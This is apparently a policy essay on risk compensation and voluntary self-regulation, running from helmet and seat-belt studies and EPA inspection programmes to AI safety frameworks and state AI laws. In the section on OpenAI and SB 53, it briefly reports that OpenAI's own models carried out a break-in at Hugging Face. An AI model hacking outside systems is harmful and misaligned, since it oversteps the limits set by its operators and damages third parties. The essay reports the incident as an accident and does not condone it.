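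In a 1996 article in *JAMA*, Gregory Rodgers, of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, allowed for long-run trends in deaths from prescription drugs and found that child-resistant caps had saved children's lives. If he is right, parents may have become less careful, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi conceded that he could not separate the effect of the rule requiring the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

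Parents do bypass child-resistant caps, but often for reasons that have little to do with feeling safe. CNN (2020) reported on a study of 4,496 calls to five poison centres in Arizona, Florida and Georgia. More than half of the young children who had swallowed prescription pills got them after an adult had removed the pills from their packaging, mostly to make the medicine easier to reach. Viscusi counted caps left off bottles as part of the lulling effect, but someone who moves pills to a dish because the bottle is hard to open may know that the dish is dangerous. A published AI safety policy can make a regulator less careful only by creating a sense of safety, because it doesn't make the regulator's work harder in the way that a stiff cap makes a bottle harder to open.

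### When other people relax

In these cases people relaxed about a danger that they or their families faced, or that their own driving created. The argument about AI companies instead concerns onlookers, who see a sign that someone else has taken precautions and adjust their own behaviour. The closest parallel in road safety is a driver who sees a cyclist wearing a helmet.

In *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Ian Walker, a psychologist at the University of Bath, describes riding 320 kilometres through Salisbury and Bristol on a bicycle fitted with an ultrasonic distance sensor and a hidden camera. He held a fixed distance from the edge of the road, and every few kilometres he changed that distance, or put his helmet on or took it off. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him. On average they passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore the helmet. When he compared the closest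 quarter of passes with the most distant quarter, he found that the helmet raised the odds of a close pass by a factor of about 1.4.

The type of vehicle and the cyclist's apparent sex affected passing distance more than the helmet did. The average car passed 1.33 metres away and the average bus 23 centimetres closer, according to CORDIS's *Cyclists wearing helmets at greater risk*. In a smaller test on one road in Salisbury, Walker wore a long wig to look like a woman from behind, and drivers gave him 14 centimetres more room.

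Walker offered two explanations for the helmet's effect. Drivers might think a collision would do less harm to a cyclist wearing a helmet. Or they might think a collision was less likely, because people who wear helmets seem experienced and won't swerve. An earlier British study had found that drivers see helmeted cyclists as more serious, sensible and predictable. Walker could not tell which explanation was right, but he doubted many drivers regard any collision with a cyclist as acceptable.

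A legislator who reads a company's safety framework might conclude that its safeguards would contain a particular danger, and worry less about that danger. Or she might conclude that the company is run by serious people, much as drivers seem to assume that cyclists in helmets are serious riders. She could then worry less about everything the company does, including dangers the framework never mentions.

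Six years later Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the data Walker had put online. After they allowed for the size of the vehicle, the city and the distance from the kerb, the average difference shrank to 5.8 centimetres but remained statistically significant. They then tested whether dangerous passes, which they defined as those within a metre, were more common with the helmet. About 5.2 per cent of drivers came that close when Walker wore a helmet and 4.1 per cent when he did not. With the other factors taken into account, the odds were 13 per cent higher with the helmet, a difference that chance could easily produce.

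The answer changes with the definition of a close pass:

| A pass counts as close if it is under | Change in the odds of a close pass with a helmet | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1 per cent higher | No |
| 1 m | 13 per cent higher | No |
| 1.5 m | 21 per cent higher | Yes |
| 2 m | 46 per cent higher | Yes |

Olivier and Walter read this pattern as a sign that drivers give helmeted cyclists less room only when there is plenty to spare. They may be right, but only 13 of the 2,355 vehicles came within 0.75 metres, too few to tell. Even for passes within one metre, the data are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds to a 68 per cent rise. Their weakest objection is that Walker recorded so many vehicles that he was bound to find something. A large sample makes a small, real difference easier to detect, but it does not make a false positive more likely.

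Walker and Robinson replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019). They argued that Olivier and Walter had lost information by sorting every pass into two groups, and that a slightly wider definition of "close" would have reversed the conclusion. By their measure, the whole distribution of passes was slightly closer when the rider wore a helmet, by just over a fifth of a standard deviation. They suggested that this small shift could still matter if near misses and collisions lie on the same scale.

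Both sides therefore accept that drivers came slightly closer to Walker on average when he wore a helmet, but neither can say whether more of them would have hit him. Walker was the only rider and knew when he was wearing the helmet, so he may also have ridden a little differently without noticing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a visible sign of safety can make strangers a little less careful, but it is poor evidence of how much harm follows.

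### Helmets and the people who wear them

A larger body of research asks whether cyclists themselves take more risks in helmets. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. The two supportive studies were Walker's overtaking experiment and a laboratory test he ran with a colleague, in which people inflated a balloon on a computer screen. Olivier co-wrote the review, so it comes from one side of the dispute, but how most of the studies are counted is not a matter of interpretation.

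But much of the evidence behind the count is weak. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets appeared to behave more safely than those without. In several of these, riders without helmets were more likely to have been drinking. Careful people are probably more likely to wear helmets, which would hide any tendency of helmets to make them less careful. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers counted all three as not supporting the idea that helmets lead people to take more risks.

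One of those three can be read another way. Norwegian researchers found that people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it. The reviewers did not count this as risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet does not prove that these riders sped up when they first wore one. That reasoning is sound, but regular wearers would also slow down if they had come to rely on their helmets. People who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed with or without one, and they are the better guide to what happens when a safety measure is new.

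Careful people may be more likely to choose helmets, which makes it hard to tell how helmets affect behaviour. A law requiring everyone to wear one avoids this problem. When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 and over who wore them rose from 25 to 77 per cent in a year, and most of the new wearers had presumably not wanted one. Cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the law, according to a report that Esmaeilikia and colleagues mention but leave out of their count because it was not peer reviewed. In another Australian study they discuss, people who wore helmets thought cycling was more dangerous than people who did not. Protective equipment can remind people of a danger as well as reassure them about it, and a system card that lists a model's faults might do the same.

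Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in the *BMJ* in 2020 that people raise the fear of risk compensation too often, and that this can lead officials to withhold measures that would protect people. An AI company that withheld an honest system card because readers might relax would also be giving up a likely benefit to avoid a harm that researchers have seldom found, though they have often looked for it.

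### How large the offset is, and what makes it larger

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a fixed level of risk they will accept and adjust their driving to keep it there. If he were right, people would cancel out the whole benefit of every safety measure by taking less care, and seat-belt laws would not have reduced deaths. The better-designed studies suggest that people cancel out none or only part of the benefit. These studies do not support a single typical figure, because most of them tested whether people became less careful without measuring how much of the benefit was lost.

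Peltzman's estimate and Viscusi's estimate for medicine-bottle caps, both 100 per cent or more, came from comparing what happened across a whole country with a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. Cohen and Einav, who could compare states with and without a seat belt law in the same year, found a much smaller effect. This is a reason to trust the earlier estimates less, but it does not prove them wrong, since cars and medicine bottles may differ from seat belts. The same caution applies to comparisons of attitudes to AI companies before and after 2023, when much else was changing.

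Viscusi's work is more useful as a guide to when an offset is likely to be large. People have to overrate the protection, and the loss is greater if the habit they relax guards against several dangers, as keeping hazardous products on a high shelf does. Outside checks on an AI company often guard against several dangers too. An inspector reviewing tests for biological weapons may notice that the company stores its model weights carelessly. If she stays away because the biological tests look thorough, nobody notices the careless storage.

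People also have to know about a protection before it can change how careful they are. A driver can feel her seat belt, but she is unlikely to drive faster because of a safer steering column she has never heard of. Companies publish safety frameworks so that people will know about them, which makes people more likely to react, whether with reassurance or suspicion.

People probably also find it easier to relax when someone else bears the risk. A driver who passes too close mainly endangers the cyclist, whereas a parent who leaves pills on the counter endangers her own child. Peltzman's theory and Walker's experiment both fit this idea, but neither tested it directly. Legislators and regulators are more like the driver than the parent, since an AI accident would mostly hurt other people, although a public official may lose her job if she ignored a warning.

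### Protection that does not work

Seat belts, helmets and child-resistant caps all provide some protection. When that protection is large, people would have to become much more careless to cancel it, which is one reason researchers so rarely find that carelessness offsets the whole benefit. A symbolic policy provides no protection, so any drop in care it causes leaves people less safe than before.

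Suppose a carmaker fitted paper seat belts that looked exactly like real ones. Suppose also that drivers became less careful by the small amount that Cohen and Einav's data could not rule out, and 250 more people outside cars died each year. With real belts, those deaths would have to be weighed against 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved, but paper belts would save no one.

A mistaken belief about a safety framework could last much longer than one about a seat belt, because outsiders have no simple way to test a framework. A suspicious driver could tug on her belt and find that it was paper. Outsiders would have to see the company's evaluations or wait for an accident, and the accidents that frameworks are meant to prevent are rare and severe.

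The research on seat belts and helmets counts against the more pessimistic versions of the argument. If people usually become only a little less careful when their protection is real, there is no obvious reason to expect them to become much less careful when it isn't, and a small drop in care does limited damage. But even a small drop makes people less safe if a symbolic policy leads them to skip checks that would have caught a danger.

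## Do inspectors, legislators and voters relax when an industry regulates itself?

Inspectors, legislators and campaigners have limited time and resources, so any of them might treat an industry's voluntary efforts as a reason to direct their attention elsewhere. American environmental and workplace-safety agencies have run voluntary programmes since the early 1980s. Some of these agencies also kept records of inspections and penalties, so researchers have been able to count what officials did as well as ask people what they thought.

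### Acting first to avoid a law

Economists began by asking why a company would do more than the law requires. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett proposed one answer in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they organise, politicians set a binding standard. Companies can therefore prevent regulation by cutting pollution just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile.

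In an example with invented numbers, a factory releases 100 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year, and its neighbours value each tonne removed at $1,000. If they spent $20,000 on a campaign, they could win a law that cut releases by 50 tonnes, which would leave them $30,000 better off. The factory instead cuts 31 tonnes on its own. A law would now cut only 19 more tonnes, worth $19,000, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the neighbours drop it. They are $31,000 better off, $1,000 more than with the law. The factory is better off too, because it removes 31 tonnes instead of 50.

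The air is dirtier than it would have been under the law, but the voluntary cut is good for everyone in the example because nobody has had to pay for a campaign. How much the factory has to offer depends on how easily its neighbours could organise. If a campaign cost $45,000, a cut of six tonnes would be enough to stop them from campaigning. The model therefore predicts that an industry will make serious concessions if its opponents are strong and token ones if they are weak.

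The neighbours in this example know what the factory is doing. If it announced a cut of 31 tonnes but made a cut of only six, neighbours who believed the announcement would not campaign, and would gain $6,000 instead of the $30,000 a campaign would have brought them. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) likewise warns that the benefits of replacing laws with voluntary action depend on companies taking genuine action. The result can also fail if the pollution drifts to another town, whose residents had no part in the decision. An AI catastrophe could hurt people far beyond any group likely to lobby for a law, so a company could satisfy its most active critics and still leave most of the danger in place.

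A company that has already paid for expensive precautions may want a law that forces its competitors to pay for them too. Voluntary action therefore doesn't prove that a company is trying to avoid regulation.

There is some evidence that companies act voluntarily where opponents are strong. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared American manufacturers in states with different numbers of members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. Where membership was 10 per cent higher, companies released roughly 3 per cent less of the toxic chemicals in the study. Innes and Sam concluded that companies were trying to prevent lobbying for stricter rules. But officials also took somewhat more enforcement action in states with many members, so the companies may instead have feared punishment under existing laws.

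### What voters, activists and officials want after companies act

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett assumed that outsiders would respond to voluntary action by asking for less regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested that assumption in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers study the activists. The experiments dealt with voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies restrain their own behaviour without a legal duty. An earlier version of the work covered six issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.

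Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The results for activists and officials are the most striking, because they know more about regulation than most voters and have more influence over it. Experienced campaigners might instead have seen a modest programme as a sign that the industry was worried, and pushed harder.

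These experiments support the first premise of the argument against publication more directly than any of the research on seat belts or helmets. They do not show that people were wrong to relax, because if a programme removes part of a problem, a law has less left to achieve. To tell whether people were falsely reassured, one would have to compare the fall in support for a law with the good each programme did.

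A small change in opinion can decide a close vote. If 54 of 100 legislators favour a bill and a voluntary programme persuades five of them to drop it, the bill fails. If 70 favour it, the bill still passes after losing five. The average effect of such programmes on support is therefore a poor guide to how many laws an industry will avoid.

Dana and Nadler, by contrast, found in two studies that a company's announcement that it is adopting a politically contested practice, such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages, can raise support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* uses McDonald's to illustrate the question. When the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might conclude that the market is dealing with the problem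 and no law is needed. Or they might realise for the first time that cages are a problem, and want a law that applies to everyone.

Later research on climate change also found that politics matters. Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan and her colleagues concluded that private initiatives may be the key to winning support for climate action, particularly among moderates and conservatives (Karoub, 2021, *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change*). This is weaker evidence about support for laws, since a conservative might support cutting carbon precisely because companies are doing it and the government is not.

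The two sets of experiments may be compatible. When one well-known company changes its practice, it shows that the change is affordable and makes its competitors look like the problem, so a law has an obvious purpose. When the whole industry signs up, no company is left for a law to bring into line, and outsiders must judge whether the promises go far enough, which is harder. That would explain why Malhotra and colleagues saw the largest effect with full participation. No single experiment has compared these explanations, and the two teams also asked about different issues.

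If this is right, Hubinger's hope that governments will regulate once most AI companies have accepted safety standards depends on some companies refusing to accept them. But by December 2025 the largest American AI companies had all published safety frameworks. An outsider who only checked whether each company had one would have found little reason to act, though the companies' commitments differ a great deal.

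All these experiments measured opinions, which can change without any change in vigilance. Inspection records avoid this problem because they show whether an inspector visited a factory.

### Inspections under the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies to join this 33/50 programme, and 1,294 did. Each participant filed a plan, and more than four in five named a specific target. Companies were legally free to break their pledges, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

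The EPA said that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement and companies that stayed out would get no special attention. Innes and Sam tested this on 1,257 facilities belonging to 319 manufacturers, using Clean Air Act inspection and enforcement records from 1989 to 1995.

Participants were much larger companies than non-participants, and the average participant had received more than 13 inspections in 1989 and 1990, compared with fewer than three for the average non-participant. Because a simple comparison would have been misleading, Innes and Sam estimated how participation changed inspections after allowing for factors such as the company's size and industry, the facility's past violations and its pollution releases the year before. The table compares participants with similar facilities outside the programme.

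| Year | Number of inspections | Chance of at least one inspection | Chance of an enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | No clear change | No clear change | 31 per cent lower |
| 1993 | 26 per cent lower | 21 per cent lower | No clear change |
| 1994 | No clear change | 21 per cent lower | No clear change |
| 1995 | 37 per cent lower | 26 per cent lower | 44 per cent lower |

These estimates hold earlier pollution constant, so they measure the credit officials gave for joining, apart from any credit for polluting less. Innes and Sam calculated that lower pollution reduced inspections by about another 6 per cent. Officials seem to have rewarded participants despite the EPA's denial. State agencies carried out some of the inspections, and their staff may not have felt bound by the EPA's statement.

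The raw figures show a smaller difference. The average number of inspections per facility rose by almost the same small amount in both groups. The share of facilities inspected at least once in a year fell from 32 to 30 per cent among participants and rose from 25 to 28 per cent among the others. Innes and Sam attributed the difference between the raw counts and their estimates to inspectors' focus on large companies in those years. Participants should therefore have seen a bigger increase than the others but did not.

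That explanation is reasonable, but it means the 37 per cent figure depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the programme, as Peltzman's estimate of road deaths did. Innes and Sam's forecast had a better basis because they could observe non-participants in the same years. There is good evidence that inspectors went easier on participants, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Whether the lost inspections mattered

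According to the EPA's own figures, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, and non-participants by 43 per cent. Researchers have disagreed about how much of the difference the programme caused. In 1999, Khanna and Damon estimated that it had lowered releases by less than 19 per cent. Innes and Sam estimated the reduction at more than 45 per cent of what participants had released in 1990. In 2011, Vidovic and Khanna found little evidence that participants had cut more than other facilities would have.

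Much of the dispute concerns cuts that companies made before the programme existed. The EPA measured progress from 1988 but sent its first invitations in 1991, so a company could join and immediately count three years of earlier reductions. Innes and Sam checked whether participants had joined because they were already close to the target. By 1990, participants in their sample had cut their releases by only 18.5 per cent from the 1988 level, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants. This counters the claim that participants were relying on earlier cuts, but it doesn't show how much they would have cut later without the programme.

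If Innes and Sam are right about the size of the effect, the programme was a clear gain for the air. They measured releases over the same years in which inspectors were easing off, so their estimate already includes any harm that the missing inspections did to control of those 17 chemicals. The timing is also reassuring, because participants made between 70 and 85 per cent of the improvement in 1992 and inspections did not fall until 1993. But participants made little further progress once inspections fell. They may have run out of cheap ways to cut pollution, or noticed that fewer people were checking.

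If Vidovic and Khanna are right, officials scrutinised participants less in return for cuts that would have happened anyway. Even that would do no harm if the missing inspections would have achieved nothing. Innes and Sam found no reliable link between the number of inspections a company received in one year and its releases of the 17 chemicals in the next. This is not very surprising, because the programme asked for cuts beyond what the law required, and inspectors cannot order those.

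Any serious loss would therefore have come from missing other faults that a visiting inspector might have noticed. Innes and Sam studied releases of the chemicals the programme covered, so their estimates could miss an increase in other violations. They also relied on figures that the factories reported themselves, and inspections are one way the government catches false reports.

Neighbours and local groups can also report violations, which is partly why facilities faced enforcement action in 6.6 per cent of the years in which they were not inspected, compared with 8.6 per cent of the years in which they were. Inspectors visited less often in states with many Sierra Club members, though officials there took more enforcement action. Innes and Sam inferred that inspectors leave some of the work to environmentalists where there are many of them. The risk is that each group of outsiders assumes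 another is checking.

### Less scrutiny as a reward for confessing

Companies that joined 33/50 promised to improve, whereas those using the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, had to admit that they had broken the law. They would set up regular internal audits, report any violation within 21 days of finding it, and usually correct it within 60. In return, the EPA reduced or waived the penalty and gave a loose assurance that it would not seek a criminal prosecution. The policy did not cover repeated violations or those that had caused serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities reported their own violations, which ranged from badly labelled containers to missing pollution controls.

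The EPA again said that its inspections would continue. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked its staff how they reacted when a facility reported its own violations. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of the facility. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a plant that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer recalled that the agency had tended to treat such reports as a warning sign. Regulators could disagree in the same way about an honest system card, since one may see a list of a model's faults as candour and another may see it as a reason to investigate.

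Among facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Toffel and Short compared those that had reported their own violations with those that had not. They counted inspections and accidental releases of toxic chemicals from burst tanks, leaks and spills ("one-time releases"). They chose accidents because a company that really audits itself should find a corroded tank before it fails.

On average, facilities that had reported themselves went on to have fewer accidents, and inspectors visited them less. Both results came from facilities that already had clean records. Those with a history of violations showed no sign of having fewer accidents and no clear drop in inspections. Toffel and Short called the drop in visits an "inspection holiday", and inspectors appear to have given it to the right facilities. In the finished article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they concluded more broadly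 that companies that reported themselves had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggested that the lighter enforcement "was warranted".

This is the best evidence from any of these programmes that outsiders can have good reason to relax. Like the research on 33/50, however, it relies on facilities' own reports, in this case of accidents, and staff who expect fewer inspections might also record spills less thoroughly. That alone is unlikely to explain Toffel and Short's results, because staff at plants with poor records would probably be at least as tempted to hide spills.

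Toffel and Short described regulators shifting their enforcement effort away from companies that had reported themselves. About half of the states had told the EPA that they lacked the resources to meet their inspection commitments, and campaigners had found hundreds of important facilities that nobody had inspected in two years. When inspectors are this scarce, skipping a well-run plant lets them visit a worse one, so total scrutiny stays the same and may do more good.

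The prospect of fewer inspections can also persuade a company to improve. In a 2006 model by John Maxwell and Christopher Decker, a regulator offers to inspect a company less if it invests in preventing violations, the company invests, and its compliance improves enough to justify the lighter inspection. The history of 33/50 fits the first part of this account, because companies that had recently faced enforcement were more likely to join. In such cases regulators accept *V*, the fall in the danger that outsiders remove, to obtain *A*, the company's improvement. However, Toffel and Short pointed out that the model assumes the regulator can see exactly what the company has invested.

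### Exemptions that agencies put in writing

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces from routine inspections if they have a comprehensive safety system and a low injury rate. Inspectors relax here because the rules require it, so the important question is whether the exempt workplaces are as safe as they appear on paper.

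In 2004, when OSHA's voluntary programmes were more than 20 years old, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA lacked the data to assess fully whether they worked. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no formal national way of evaluating a safety-reporting programme it had started in 1975. Neither finding means that the programmes failed. But OSHA had given up routine inspections for two decades without being able to show what it had gained in return, and inspections were one way it could have found out.

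OSHA at least asked for something related to safety, whereas the EPA once agreed to shield livestock feedlots from enforcement if they joined a study of their air emissions. The study may have been useful, but feedlots did not have to pollute less to qualify.

### Signals that are too costly to fake

Inspectors can rarely see how careful a company is, so they look for signals. The Audit Policy worked better as a signal than most voluntary programmes, and Toffel and Short explained why with an idea from economics. A signal separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones find it "too costly to fake".

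If an inspection holiday is worth $100,000 a year to each of two plants, whether they join the program depends on what it costs them to audit themselves and report what they find. This costs the careful plant $50,000, because it finds little. It would cost the careless plant $400,000, because an honest audit would uncover serious violations that it would have to fix. Only the careful plant joins, so an inspector can reasonably visit only the careless one. If joining were free, both plants would join, and the membership list wouldn't help the inspector tell them apart.

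Many programmes required almost nothing of their members. The EPA advertised WasteWise, a waste-reduction programme, by telling companies that they could decide how much time and money to invest. They had to fill in a short form, but could choose to invest nothing more. The EPA also gave members of another programme, Performance Track, ready-made advertisements, press releases and flags, regardless of their results. Regulators kept the requirements low to attract members, so outsiders could learn little about a company from its membership.

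A signal that justifies less scrutiny stops being reliable if scrutiny falls too far, because the reward for joining can then exceed the cost even for the careless plant. If inspectors stopped visiting members altogether, that plant, which has the most to hide, might value the change at $500,000 and decide to join. It could also cheat by skipping the real audit and reporting only a minor violation, such as a mislabelled drum. Officials can prevent this only by continuing to make some visits, as the EPA's enforcement office recognised when it wrote that inspections lend credibility to self-monitoring.

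Even under the Audit Policy, the cost of confessing was not enough to make a confession reliable. Plants with poor records also confessed, and they did not improve afterward. Inspectors avoided being misled because they considered each confession alongside what they already knew about the plant. Toffel and Short noted that people tend to interpret ambiguous signals as confirming their existing opinions. This does little damage when inspectors have decades of compliance records, because their opinions are usually well founded. A regulator of AI companies has a much shorter record to consult, and could end up trusting whichever company already had the better reputation.

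A careless AI company can write a safety framework about as easily as a careful one. California now requires large developers to publish one, so having a framework no longer distinguishes the careless from the careful among them. A promise to halt at a capability threshold would burden a reckless company more than a careful one, but only if outsiders could tell when the model had reached the threshold. Openness to people who can embarrass the company is harder to fake. An AI developer that gives outside testers its internal models and lets them publish what they find takes a risk that grows with the number of problems it is hiding, much as a factory does when it reports its own violations. The signal is weaker if the company can choose which findings the testers publish.

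## Have company safety frameworks delayed or shaped AI law?

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, as defenders of the first frameworks had hoped governments would. Congress has passed no such law, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump responded to a series of AI safety failures with a voluntary agreement. Critics who feared that frameworks would take the place of law can cite the federal response as evidence.

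### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to AI models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. The bill went much further than the European Union's AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many AI companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

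One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was a version of the false-reassurance argument, applied to a law instead of a company policy. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest models might give people "a false sense of security", because smaller models could prove just as dangerous. He did not offer the companies' own frameworks as a substitute. The veto came four months after sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, but the timing alone is weak evidence that their promise helped defeat the bill.

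SB 1047 would also have required developers to write a safety protocol, which is much the same as a safety framework. Wiener therefore based even this strict bill partly on the kind of document that companies had begun to publish a year earlier.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on AI policy, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that dropped the shutdown requirement. Legislators had added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from their own bill, the RAISE Act, after fierce opposition.

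The duty to publish a framework survived in both states. Most of the companies concerned had already written one, so this duty would add little burden, whereas compulsory outside evaluation would have been new. That fits the economists' prediction that an industry's opponents can end up winning no more than the industry has already conceded voluntarily. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies lobby hardest against the rules that burden them most.

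### Who has cited voluntary action, and to what end

The clearest statements that companies can be left to police themselves came from the White House two years after the veto. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising controls on their models, outside evaluations and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said that it "really is a form of protection", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

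David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean Sacks considered the job done. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He gave other reasons for the delay, saying that members could not agree and that progress in AI had made an earlier House report obsolete.

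The companies were more cautious about the accord they had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, each called it "a start". But Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Zuckerberg had circulated the first draft himself and had discussed the idea with Johnson days before the meeting. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, said it was in the companies' own interest that people "feel that we are actually building things safely", and that the signatories would have to make their promises more specific.

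This is the closest thing on record to an AI industry effort to avoid a law by acting first. An executive drafted voluntary terms and took them to the politician who controls the House agenda, and the president praised self-policing on the day they were signed. But Trump had opposed regulation long before the accord, so it cannot have caused his opposition and at most made it easier to defend.

Companies have also used their frameworks to argue for laws. While California and New York were debating their bills, Anthropic published a model disclosure rule for legislators to adopt, and it later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI called for government licensing of powerful models in 2023 but later opposed SB 53. On 2 June 2026 it proposed a federal law based on the ones in California, New York and Illinois, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology.

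Two months later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had fought, "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links the change of position to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models had carried out. This accident seems to have changed the company's position more than two years of publishing frameworks had.

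### How the laws turn a policy into a duty

Suppose the company training Heron promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before release. In 2025 it could have skipped the test and risked only its reputation, but now it would be breaking California's SB 53. If it had never made the promise, it could skip the test legally, because SB 53 requires developers to have a framework and follow it but lets them choose most of its content.

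The table compares the three main sets of rules. The details of scope, outside evaluation and reporting come from CSIS.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
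| Main duties | Publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents | The same | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | The same | Part of the code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
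| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Present state | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

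Europe's AI Act is binding but states companies' duties in broad terms. A voluntary code of practice spells out how to meet them. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework and publish at least a summary. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people. The industry complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group drafting that part of the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

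The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. Its law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which California and New York had dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states' laws as enacted. Michigan legislators are considering a bill with the same requirement, but it is not close to passing.

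*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach. It argues that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, but could act too late if they wait for certainty. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. The state should then learn enough to write better rules later. One co-author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser to the paper has joined OpenAI, though the merits of the argument do not depend on who makes it.

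So far, California law relies more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they do. The attorney general can now investigate and sue a company that breaks its own safety framework, which nobody could do before 2026, and companies must report serious incidents to the state. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine a model before its release. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

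### When the company writes its own rule

A law of this kind can discourage specific promises, because a company that tells the public more can face a fine that an equally careful company avoids. For example, two companies might each plan to run 20 safety tests on a new model and each miss one by mistake. The company that listed all 20 in its framework has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million, while the company that promised to test "as appropriate" owes nothing.

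*Mandated Self-Regulation: The Danger of Cosmetic Compliance* (2010), by the economist Paul Calcott, analyses rules that require firms to regulate themselves. The main danger it identifies is that a firm can satisfy the government with the visible parts of a safety system while leaving its conduct much the same. An AI company could do this by writing a strict framework and ignoring it, which is illegal under SB 53, or by writing a loose one and following it, which may be legal.

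Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a legal document separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher compares the two in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. By her account, the legal document defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not enforce.

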